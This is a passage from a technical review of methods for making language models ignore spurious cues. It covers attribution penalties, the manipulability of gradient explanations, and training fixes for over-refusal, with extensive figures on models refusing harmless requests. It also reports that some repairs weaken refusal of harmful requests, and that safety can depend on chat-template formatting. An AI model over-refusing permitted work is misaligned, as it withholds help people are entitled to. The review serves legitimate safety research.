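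Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their average importance before and after the repair. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, while dehumanising words such as "infection" and "poisoned" rose into the top 20. So did "stayed", which climbed 5,606 places. Its rise may be noise or a new cue, but nobody tested what happens when the word is changed.

### Tests on unseen data, contrast sets and single abilities

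*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared many versions of the penalty on a wider range of tests. Most of these versions work in the opposite direction to Liu and Avci's, pushing attribution towards the words that people marked as justifying each label. The model was BigBird, which is similar to BERT but accepts longer texts.

They used three types of test. Unseen datasets cover the same task as the training data but come from another source. Contrast sets pair examples with edited, counterfactual versions, and a model is consistent on an example if it gets the original and every edited version right. Functional tests use template sentences to check one ability at a time, such as coping with typos or negation.

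The table compares ordinary training with one of the better versions, which multiplies each gradient by its input and penalises the absolute difference between the product and the human marks. The sentiment models trained on short film reviews and the inference models on SNLI sentence pairs. Figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
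| Same source, short film reviews (accuracy) | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| Unseen dataset, Amazon reviews (accuracy) | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| Unseen dataset, Yelp reviews (accuracy) | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| Unseen dataset, long film reviews (accuracy) | 89.8 | 95.5 |
| Unseen dataset, inference on MNLI (F1) | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Contrast set, film reviews (consistency) | 73.9 | 81.5 |
| Contrast set, inference (consistency) | 16.8 | 17.5 |

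The penalty made no difference on familiar data. It improved results on most other tests, but not on the consistency of inference. On functional tests, models guided through their gradients failed less often than ordinary ones, while guidance through attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others, gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced the marks on individual examples with general lists of sentiment words, the gains on unseen datasets and contrast sets remained, but the gradient-guided models no longer did better than ordinary ones on functional tests.

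Joshi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is closer to Liu and Avci's repair, with less encouraging results. They trained hate-speech classifiers on Stormfront with a penalty for relying on named group words, then added up the gaps in false-positive rates between groups, so a total of zero would mean no gaps.

| Penalty | Stormfront | Tweets | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
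| Squared error | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| Absolute error | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Group words must score below other words | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Two other versions also widened the gaps on all three datasets, so four of the five penalties made the bias worse. The researchers' scaling of the scores may explain the conflict with Liu and Avci, who also used squared error. The researchers converted each attribution to a number between 0 and 1, with a neutral attribution becoming 0.5, and then set the target for group words to 0. An attribution must be strongly negative to reach that target, so the penalty may have taught the models to count group words against the correct label instead of ignoring them. For a harmless post, that would mean counting them as signs of hate. The version that only compared words with each other had no such target.

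### Low attribution without less reliance

The main objection to all these penalties is that training can lower a word's score without making the model ignore the word. Suppose a model's output is F(a, b) = a(b − ½), where a and b are 1 if words A and B are present and 0 if not. With both present the output is ½, and deleting A lowers it to 0, so the model uses A. But integrated gradients, starting from an empty text, gives A a score of zero, because the gradient for A rises steadily from −½ to +½ along the path and the two halves cancel. If A never appears without B in training, a penalty on A's score is therefore zero on every training example.

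Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found something similar in trained models. Like Joshi and colleagues, they trained BigBird on short film reviews, with a penalty that guided it towards words people had marked as relevant. They then also measured attribution with methods that the training had not targeted. For the top layer's attention weights, which the penalty targeted, agreement with the human marks rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. For a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers, agreement barely moved, from 58.5 to 58.4, so the penalty had left the computation outside the top layer much as it was.

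These models still did slightly better on unseen datasets, by 0.2 to 2.1 points over 15 runs, partly because fewer runs went badly. The gains Joshi and colleagues report may therefore have little to do with relying on the right words. Their ordinary models' scores varied by almost seven points between runs on the long film reviews, where the gain looked largest.

Ferreira and colleagues next forced the penalty down to a low value. This changed the other attribution scores too, but only when the guided method covered the whole network, and it reduced accuracy. With the gradient multiplied by the input, F1 on long film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8. Ignoring 25 named words constrains a model much less than relying only on the marked ones, so a penalty on a short list may reduce accuracy less.

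Someone can also mislead an attribution method on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered BERT classifiers so that gradients pointed to irrelevant words while predictions barely changed. Of the methods they tested, integrated gradients was affected least. A developer who has trained against one attribution score should therefore retest with a different one and with a sensitivity test.

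### Penalising the steepest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, respond to the unreliability of gradients by changing the penalty. Because the output may be flat at a training example but steep a short distance away, they penalise the largest gradient that occurs anywhere near the example:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\,\big\|$$

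The mask m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and ξ is any change smaller than ε. So the search for the steepest point changes only the irrelevant features.

This links attribution to sensitivity. If the largest gradient in the region is δ, changing the irrelevant features within that region can't move the output by more than δε. A low penalty at a single point doesn't guarantee such a limit. The paper gives a looser bound with an extra term, and its proof wrongly assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the curvature. The δε bound doesn't need that assumption.

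Finding the exact maximum gradient is impractical for a neural network, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first samples random changes and keeps the largest gradient it finds, and the second searches for a large gradient step by step. Both can miss the true maximum. The third uses interval arithmetic to calculate an upper bound on the gradient, though this may be far above the true maximum.

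The researchers tested the penalties on the digits with grey squares and on film reviews with planted names. In the reviews, "spielberg" opened every positive training example and "jonah" every negative one. In testing, one of the two names, chosen at random, appeared at a random position in each review. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with accuracy on the worst group of test examples in brackets.

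| Training | Digits | Film reviews (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 (22.4) | 50.0 (0.1) |
| Gradient penalty at one point | 92.2 (85.4) | 71.4 (64.7) |
| Steepest of random samples | 93.3 (88.9) | 78.2 (74.0) |
| Steepest found by search | 93.5 (89.5) | 86.8 (83.0) |
| Calculated ceiling | 97.0 (94.7) | – |

Ordinary BERT relied on the names so completely that it got almost every example in the worst group wrong. The search-based penalty corrected most of these errors, even though the names were in different positions than in training. Because these gains are in accuracy when the cue is misleading, they could not have come merely from changing the attribution scores while the reliance remained. But the test used the same names as training, so the result shows transfer to new positions, not to new words. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with several shortcuts may compensate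 by relying more on unmarked ones, which they regard mainly as a problem for the diagnosis.

Their results also suggest that some of the benefit earlier work credited to the older penalties may have come from weight decay, which keeps all the parameters small. On the digits, accuracy with the single-point penalty hardly depended on how many training images had marked squares, but it changed a lot with the strength of weight decay.

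Of the four kinds of mask error tested, which included marking too little, extending the mask beyond the squares lowered accuracy the most because it also suppressed parts of the digit. For text, this suggests leaving a word off the list if it is often legitimately relevant to the prediction.

### Cost and large generative models

Penalties on attribution need little human effort but a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues estimate that half an hour spent marking relevant words helped on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours spent labelling new examples. The extra computation comes from working out how the attribution changes with each parameter, which for gradient methods means taking the gradient of a gradient. Integrated gradients repeats this at every point along its path.

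| Method | Training time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Liu and Avci, 50 points on the path | 30 times |
| Liu and Avci, 10 points on the path | 6 times |
| Kennedy and colleagues, context-averaged masking | 3.9 times |
| Kennedy and colleagues, plain masking | 2.5 times |

If fine-tuning took 30 times as long, a one-day run would take a month. The text models in these studies were all about the size of BERT or smaller, so the evidence doesn't show whether the penalties work on large generative models. The calculated ceiling looks the least likely to scale up, because it becomes looser in larger networks and its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers.

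For generated text, a developer also has to choose which output to attribute. A toxicity classifier produces one score, while a chatbot produces a probability for every token of its answer. The developer could penalise the effect of "kill" on one quantity, such as the probability that the answer begins with a refusal, but the model might then refuse later in the answer. Attributing every token of a 200-token answer would take 200 sets of attribution scores.

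Plain masking is the easiest of these penalties to apply to a large model, because it only needs a second run without the word. Penalising the squared difference between the two outputs is in effect consistency training where the only change to the prompt is deleting a listed word. But in Kennedy and colleagues' test, plain masking was less selective than context-averaged masking and lowered F1 on Gab posts by almost four points.

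## Contrasting examples built from words that trigger refusal

Penalising attribution takes a lot of compute in a large chatbot, and the penalty covers only the words on its list. Another approach needs less compute because it uses attribution only once, to choose words, and then fine-tunes the model on ordinary examples that contain them. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

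Over-refusal often comes from safety training, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. Verbs such as "kill" and "attack" appear in this data mostly with refusals. According to *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026), the model learns to link the verb itself to refusing. Training on helpful answers to harmless requests with the same verbs should weaken that link. The training data still needs the harmful requests and their refusals, or the model may learn to answer everything.

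### How DeShortcut-Align builds its examples

DeShortcut-Align, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It starts with a harmful request that the model has refused. It replaces one token of the request with a neutral mask and measures how much this changes the probability of the original refusal. The result is the token sensitivity score:

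$$\mathrm{TSS}_m(i) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(r_t \mid X_m^{-i}, c, r_{<t})}{p(r_t \mid X_m, c, r_{<t})}\right|$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns, X is the request, and X with the superscript −i is the request with token i masked. c is the model's reasoning, n is the number of tokens in the refusal, r_t is the token at position t, and r_<t denotes the tokens before it. The subscript m is the form of the prompt. The method averages each token's score over three forms: the request alone, the request inside the usual chat markers, and the request with an added instruction to reason first. In one example, the opening word "Imagine" scored far above the other tokens, but only when the request stood alone.

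The score has two limitations. Because it uses the absolute value, a token that makes refusal less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. The method also keeps the model's reasoning fixed when it masks a token. If the reasoning already mentions insider trading, masking "insider" in the request may hardly affect the refusal that follows.

The method then selects the 15 highest-scoring tokens, or half the tokens if the request has fewer than 30. GPT-4o writes a harmless request of similar length that must contain all of them, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer. In the paper's example, the harmful request is for insider trading tips. The selected tokens include "unpublished" and "reveal", but also ordinary words such as "Begin", "sought" and "prices". The harmless request is for a conference presentation on market dynamics. It omits "insider" and "illicit", which were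 both in the harmful request, so the score probably ranked them too low for selection.

The last part of the method deals with the chat template, the fixed text around a message that marks who is speaking. Safety training can tie refusals to this text, so that a model refuses a harmful request inside the template and answers it without. Liu and colleagues therefore run each harmful example a second time with the template hidden from the model and train it to give the same answer:

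$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y \mid X) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y \mid X_{\text{cf}})$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the answer y. The second is a form of consistency training, where X_cf is the same input with the template hidden and α is 0.5. The reinforcement learning version adds a similar term, but only for answers that GPT-4o scored as good.

Strictly speaking, DeShortcut-Align prevents a fault rather than repairing one. It scores words using the model before safety training and includes the harmless examples in that training from the start.

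### What each part contributes

The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in percent. Over-refusal is the average over three collections of harmless requests, with 100 requests from each. The template gap is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Training | Over-refusal | Harmful requests handled safely | Same, without template | Template gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
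| No safety training | 1.7 | 46.4 | 45.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised, standard | 48.7 | 90.2 | 77.4 | 12.8 |
| Supervised, harmless examples only | 28.0 | 85.9 | 71.5 | 14.4 |
| Supervised, template term only | 48.0 | 91.1 | 86.2 | 4.8 |
| Supervised, both | 33.7 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard | 74.3 | 99.9 | 93.4 | 6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, harmless examples only | 28.7 | 98.4 | 85.5 | 12.9 |
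| Reinforcement learning, template term only | 70.0 | 99.3 | 96.6 | 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, both | 31.0 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 3.6 |

With reinforcement learning, the full method reduced over-refusal from 74.3% to 31.0% in the 7B model. Over-refusal also fell from 42.3% to 20.3% in a 14-billion-parameter model and from 34.0% to 18.7% in Qwen3-4B. The harmless examples account for almost all of the 7B model's improvement, since the template term alone lowered over-refusal by only about four points.

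Without the template term, however, the harmless examples nearly doubled the template gap, from 6.5 to 12.9 points. The model handled 98.4% of harmful requests safely inside the template but only 85.5% without it, compared with 93.4% without it after standard training. The model seems to have relied more on formatting when words became less useful for deciding what to refuse. Liu and colleagues attribute this reliance on shortcuts to simplicity bias, and use gradient starvation to explain why a model that has learned them learns little about the user's intent.

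The evidence for replacement is only suggestive. It rests on a comparison of two separately trained models, apparently with one run each, and about three-quarters of the increase came from one of the three test sets. In supervised fine-tuning the gap rose by only 1.5 points. It varied more than that across three runs of standard supervised training on a smaller model, from 21.1 to 25.3.

Adding the template term narrowed the gap in the reinforcement-learning model to 3.6 points, but only because the model became less safe with the template, so the smaller gap makes the full method look better than it is. Without the template, the model handled 93.4% of harmful requests safely, the same as after standard training. The other two models improved without the template, from 87.9% to 91.3% for the 14B model and from 86.1% to 92.9% for Qwen3-4B.

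The refusal rate on harmful requests fell only slightly, from 99.9% to 97.1%, but the loss matters in practice. On one test of 370 harmful requests from real chatbot conversations, the 7B model handled one request unsafely after standard reinforcement learning and 17 after the full method. The loss was larger in supervised fine-tuning, averaging about four points.

The remaining 31% over-refusal may partly reflect how the training rewarded answers. GPT-4o gave half the reward for answering a harmless request helpfully and the other half for recognising that the request might look sensitive. The over-refusal test counts an answer with an unwarranted safety warning as a failure, and the second half of the reward may have encouraged some of these warnings.

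Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models had picked up other shortcuts, using attacks that were not part of the training. The model trained with the full method handled 97.7% of these attacks safely, compared with 92.7% after standard reinforcement learning. This is good evidence about harmful requests, but it doesn't show whether some new cue now makes the model refuse harmless ones, the fault the examples were meant to fix.

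### How much of the gain needs attribution

Liu and colleagues tested whether the choice of words matters by repeating the supervised training with harmless requests built around words chosen in other ways. None of these runs used the template term.

| Words chosen by | Over-refusal | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| No harmless examples | 48.7 | 90.2 |
| Random choice | 35.3 | 80.2 |
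| Gradient multiplied by input | 34.3 | 80.1 |
| Attention | 32.7 | 85.3 |
| Token sensitivity score | 28.0 | 85.9 |

Examples built from randomly chosen words lowered over-refusal by 13.3 points, and those built from words chosen by the sensitivity score lowered it by 20.7, so nearly two-thirds of the gain did not need attribution. The remaining 7.4 points are 22 of the 300 harmless requests, 13 of them from a single test set.

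This comparison may understate what attribution contributes, because the random examples were probably similar to the ones built from high-scoring tokens. The method picks ten tokens from a 20-token request, and ten tokens picked at random would include about five of the ten with the highest scores. GPT-4o's prompt also included the original harmful request in every condition, so the requests it wrote around random words probably stayed close to the same topic. A developer could still get most of the benefit by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones without calculating any scores.

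Attribution made more difference to safety. The share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell by ten points with random words, but by only about four with words chosen by the sensitivity score. Liu and colleagues suggest that random words made the harmless requests less coherent. The safety advantage depended on the attribution method, as words chosen by gradients gave almost the same results as random ones. Masking two neighbouring tokens at a time instead of one also removed the advantage, leaving over-refusal at 33.3% and safe handling at 79.7%.

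A carefully assembled training set may do about as well without attribution. The harmful requests in these experiments came from STAR-1, a small published set of safety examples. Training on STAR-1 as published gave 35.0% over-refusal and 90.7% safe handling, compared with 33.7% and 86.1% for the full supervised version of DeShortcut-Align. DeShortcut-Align's clear advantage was its smaller template gap, 3.6 points against 15.4 for STAR-1, but the template term doesn't use word scores.

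The largest reduction in over-refusal was 43 points, in reinforcement learning, but it was not compared with a run that used random words. We therefore cannot tell how much of the reduction depended on using attribution to choose the words.

Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of harmful and harmless requests that shared the same high-scoring words. After standard reinforcement learning, the model refused 94.7% of the harmless requests. The full method reduced this to 32.7%. Because the same process generated these requests and the training examples, the result shows transfer only to new inputs of the same kind. XSTest, which is hand-written, is a harder test, and over-refusal on it fell by a similar proportion, from 70% to 29%. But the results do not separate trigger words that appeared in training from those that did not, so they don't show whether repairing over-refusal on "kill" would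 also repair it on "murder".

### Examples matched to the harmful requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) built harmless examples without using attribution scores. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after the harmful intent is removed. This includes ordinary phrases such as "Can you help me" and harmless events such as making a video. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request to remove only the harmful part, and they kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally.

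They first tested how close a harmless request must be to the training data before a model refuses it. GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions in three steps, each further from the original. The table gives the percentage of requests that two models refused before and after safety training. The Llama 3 model had previously been modified to refuse less.

| Harmless version of the request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
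|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful part removed | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Same content in other words | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Rewording alone made almost no difference to refusals. They fell substantially only when the request lost several details, which suggests that the models had tied refusal to the content of the training requests and not just to particular words. The reworded versions keep some of the original vocabulary, such as "filing cabinet", so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of content and wording. Even so, it suggests that a repair based on a list of words may not be enough.

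To repair the models, Xue and colleagues trained them on harmful requests paired with refusals, plus one of two sets of harmless examples. One set had 248 examples matched to the harmful requests, and the other had about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the results for Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning, in percent. The test used an especially difficult subset of OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic.

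| Test | Before safety training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless chat requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmless requests resembling harmful ones refused (JailbreakBench) | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Difficult OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
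| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The matched examples did far better than a set of general examples almost 90 times as large. But a model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions should not refuse 96% of school maths problems, so the general examples may have done badly because of how the researchers set up that training run. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the general examples caused no refusals on the maths problems. The size of the advantage in the table is therefore doubtful, although the matched examples also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests in every other combination of model and training method.

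Xue and colleagues' own tables contradict their claim that their method reduces refusals of harmless requests to below the level before safety training. Across five tests and four combinations of model and training method, refusals were above that level in 16 cases, equal to it in two and below it in two. One decrease was large, from 56% to 39% on the JailbreakBench requests, and the other was about half a percentage point. Every model trained on matched examples refused more than half of the difficult OR-Bench prompts, compared with 5% to 17% before safety training.

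The matched examples also made the models less safe than the general ones did. The loss was largest in reinforcement learning, where the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. When the researchers dropped one detail from each matched example before training, the model answered 3.5% of SORRY-Bench requests instead of 8.0%, but its refusal rate on harmless chat requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with the general examples. The repair thus worked well only when the harmless examples stayed very close to the harmful ones.

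Fine-tuning a finished model on harmless examples alone can also weaken its refusal of harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca alone weakened refusal in all 21 fine-tuned versions of seven chat models. The share of harmful requests that they answered rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Xue and colleagues avoided this by training on refusals at the same time, and a developer repairing a finished model would need to do the same.

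### Changing the refusals instead

The two methods so far add harmless requests, whereas *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) changes only the answers to harmful ones. In safety training, these answers typically open with a stock sentence, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then explain what is wrong with the request. Because the stock sentence is the same for every request, a model can learn to produce it from a superficial cue. The explanation has to fit the request, so training on it is more likely to teach the model what the request means.

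They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied the safety answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests answered, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence first, then explanation | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Explanation first, stock sentence last | 60% | 2% and 4% |
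| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Removing the stock sentence reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 61% to 29%, so part of the over-refusal came from the form of the refusals and not from the words in the requests. The improvement is close to DeShortcut-Align's on the same test, and it required no attribution or extra harmless requests. The models and training methods differ, so the figures don't show which repair is better.

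Training on explanations alone again made the model slightly less safe on direct requests. On four tests with attacks, it answered 20% of harmful requests on average, compared with 21% for the model trained on the usual answers. Since the two repairs change different parts of the training data, a developer could combine them.

### Measuring over-refusal

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. This method would not work for the models that Kim and Kim trained to refuse without such phrases, so they used another language model as a judge. Safety classifiers are also unsuitable. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that refusing a harmless request is safe, so a classifier that looks for unsafe content will not flag it.

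The older collections are also becoming too easy for strong models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models thousands of harmless prompts from existing tests and found the classic tests close to saturated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. But models that do well on short written prompts may still over-refuse elsewhere. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt mentioned a legal setting. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured average over-refusal of up to 66.2% in models that take spoken requests. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that refusal can depend on the grammatical form of a request. It also found that more varied training data reduces this dependence but is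 unlikely to remove every such cue.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to longer conversations. Its first collection has 340 safe and 240 unsafe single prompts, with the words most likely to cause refusal marked in each. Its second has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. In one scenario, the user is learning German and asks for translations of alarming sentences. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of the safe single prompts. In the scenarios, it fully complied with 70% of the first five prompts and 56% of all 20.

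The scenario results probably overstate over-refusal. Each prompt is safe within its scenario but often unsafe outside it, and the model received the scenario description only with the first prompt. With each later prompt, it received only up to four of its own recent answers. By the twentieth prompt, the conversation may have contained no sign that the request was part of a translation exercise, so some of the refusals counted as errors may have been reasonable.

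Yuan and colleagues also used the marked words to compare attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP identified these words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76 and masking with 0.71. However, the marks record the words people expected to cause refusal, which may not be the words that did. A method that correctly found an unexpected trigger, such as "Begin" or "sought" in the insider trading example, would therefore get a lower accuracy score.

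To reduce refusals without fine-tuning, they then used the words that SHAP had identified. One remedy adds an instruction to ignore the word, another has a language model rephrase the request, and a third reduces the tested model's attention to the word. The table shows, for two of the four models, the percentage of prompts each complied with.

| Remedy | Llama-2-13B, safe | Llama-2-13B, unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe |
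|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 28.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Instruction to ignore the word | 92.1 | 30.5 | 93.0 | 71.0 |
| Rephrased request | 97.5 | 32.0 | 98.7 | 70.0 |
| Less attention to the word | 96.4 | 44.0 | 96.0 | 71.5 |

Rephrasing worked best on safe prompts in both models and raised compliance with unsafe ones by only 1.5 to 3.5 points. The model still depends on the trigger word just as much, so the system has to find and replace triggers in each new request. Rephrasing may be good enough for a developer who cannot retrain the model. Reducing attention to the trigger word was riskier, especially in the older model, where compliance with unsafe prompts rose by more than half.

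### Tests built from a model's own triggers

A fixed collection also goes out of date when a new model reacts to different words. The dynamic tests of Pu and colleagues avoid this by using each model's own triggers, which integrated gradients finds in a small classifier trained on the model's responses to about 30,000 prompts. Because common words can get high scores without being distinctive, the method divides each score by how often the word occurs in English:

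$$\mathrm{AdjIG}_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{\mathrm{freq}(x_i)}$$

A word that is ten times as common as another needs ten times the attribution to rank equally. GPT-4o-mini writes a harmless prompt using the three highest-ranking words, and no word is used more than 50 times. The classifier keeps the prompts it predicts the model will refuse, and these become starting points for further prompts.

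The collection has 450,000 prompts from 25 models. Models from the same family tended to share triggers, and "sneak" ranked high in both the Qwen and Gemma families. Over-refusal fell with model size in the Llama family but rose in the Gemma and Qwen families. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models over-refuse in ordinary use, since the process selects prompts that a model is likely to refuse.

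Dividing by frequency would also put the common phrases that Xue and colleagues identified as triggers, such as "Can you help me", near the bottom of the ranking, even if the classifier relied on them.

A developer can check a repair by running the whole process again on the repaired model. If the model now answers the old prompts but refuses many of the new ones, the repair has probably moved the fault to other words. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison, since they scored words only before safety training. The two refusal rates would be comparable only if the new prompts were about as difficult as the old ones. The developer would also need harmful prompts with the same trigger words, because Pu and colleagues measure only unnecessary refusals.

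## Fine-tuning for stable answers across reworded instructions

A model's answer can change when users reword a whole instruction, even if no single word is responsible. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two prompts differed only by the word "Question", yet accuracy across the dataset was 86.3% with one and 66.9% with the other. Several repairs are therefore designed to keep answers stable across many wordings at once, without identifying a specific cue.

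### Averages can hide unstable answers

Comparing the average score of each wording misses gains and losses on individual questions that cancel out. If a model taking a two-question test answers one question correctly only with wording A and the other only with wording B, both wordings score 50% and the model looks stable.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, estimates how much instability the averages miss. If s_jl is the score for example j with wording l, the share is

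$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\max_l \bar{s}_l - \min_l \bar{s}_l}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\max_l s_{jl} - \min_l s_{jl}\big)}$$

where s̄_l is the average score of wording l over all m examples. The top of the fraction is the gap between the best and worst wordings overall, and the bottom is the average gap within a single example. The share is 0 if the same wordings are best and worst for every example, and 1 in the case of wordings A and B. Across four models and 11 datasets it averaged 54%, so comparing averages missed more than half of the instability. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task where a few wordings did badly on almost everything.

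Sadrieh's main measure is the variance of each example's score across wordings, averaged over the examples that the model gets at least roughly right with some wording. The other examples are excluded because consistently wrong answers would make the model look stable. If the model is right on a share p of an example's wordings and wrong on the rest, the variance for that example is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

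### The vocabulary of stable prompts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for words associated with stable answers. They had a language model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, giving 132,000 prompts including the originals. The rewrites included paraphrases, changes of tone, irrelevant background, hedging and typos. A second model answered the prompts and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100.

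When an instruction's average score was higher, its scores varied much less across its eleven versions. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but the average and the standard deviation are partly linked by arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 20, that one failure lowers the average and raises the standard deviation.

They then compared the vocabulary of the 3,247 instructions they classed as high-scoring and stable with that of the rest. Technical terms such as "algorithm" and "protocol" were more common in the stable group, and so were explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". These words might just be more common in tasks the model already does well, so the researchers tested whether the words themselves help by having a model add such terms and directions to other prompts. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 23% to 53% on six types of task. Average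 scores rose on four of them but fell by 8% on creative writing and 2% on medical questions.

However, the added words also narrowed the request. In one example, a request for a function to sort a list became a request for QuickSort, a particular sorting algorithm. Fewer answers fit the narrower request, so the model's answers vary less, but it may be just as sensitive to rewording as before.

Liu and Chu found that typos shifted one model's internal representation of a prompt the most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Training only on paraphrases may therefore leave out the most disruptive changes.

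### Three ways to train for stability

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on many wordings of each task's instructions. Wei and colleagues had ten language models write instructions for each task and set aside one in nine for testing. Their method, PAFT, fine-tunes the model with one randomly chosen instruction for a fixed number of steps, then switches to another. On five reading and reasoning benchmarks, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 87.6% on the unseen instructions, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. When fine-tuned with a single human-written instruction, it averaged 81.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The test instructions came from the same ten models and covered the same tasks, so the result shows transfer to new wordings similar to those used in training.

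Another approach is to penalise differences between the model's outputs. PPCL, which Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, is a form of consistency training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y \mid x) + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y \mid x') + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{JS}(\bar{p}, \bar{p}')$$

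Here x and x′ are two wordings of the same request, y is the correct answer, and p̄ and p̄′ are the model's output probabilities for the two wordings, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS measures how far each distribution is from their midpoint. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 with one wording and 0.5 with the other, and "no" the rest, the divergence is about 0.10. It is zero when the probabilities match.

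CoIN, from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, instead aligns the model's internal representations. It adds a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{h^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h^-)/\tau}}$$

Here h is the representation of a request, h⁺ represents the same request reworded, and each h⁻ represents a different request, which may have similar wording. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as h moves towards h⁺ and away from each h⁻, so the model learns to group requests by content instead of wording.

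Some evidence suggests that this is the right target. When Liu and Chu made the representations of two equivalent prompts identical at one layer, the model became less sensitive to the wording. But they intervened on the same prompts they were testing, whereas training has to produce this effect on new prompts.

### Merging gradients that conflict

Sadrieh tested whether different wordings push a model in different directions during training by computing a separate gradient for each wording of the same examples. In Llama-3.2-1B, these gradients broadly agreed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, but on 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, lost about a fifth of their length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the conflict affected 63% of the trainable parameters. The conflict was strongest in the early layers of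 both models.

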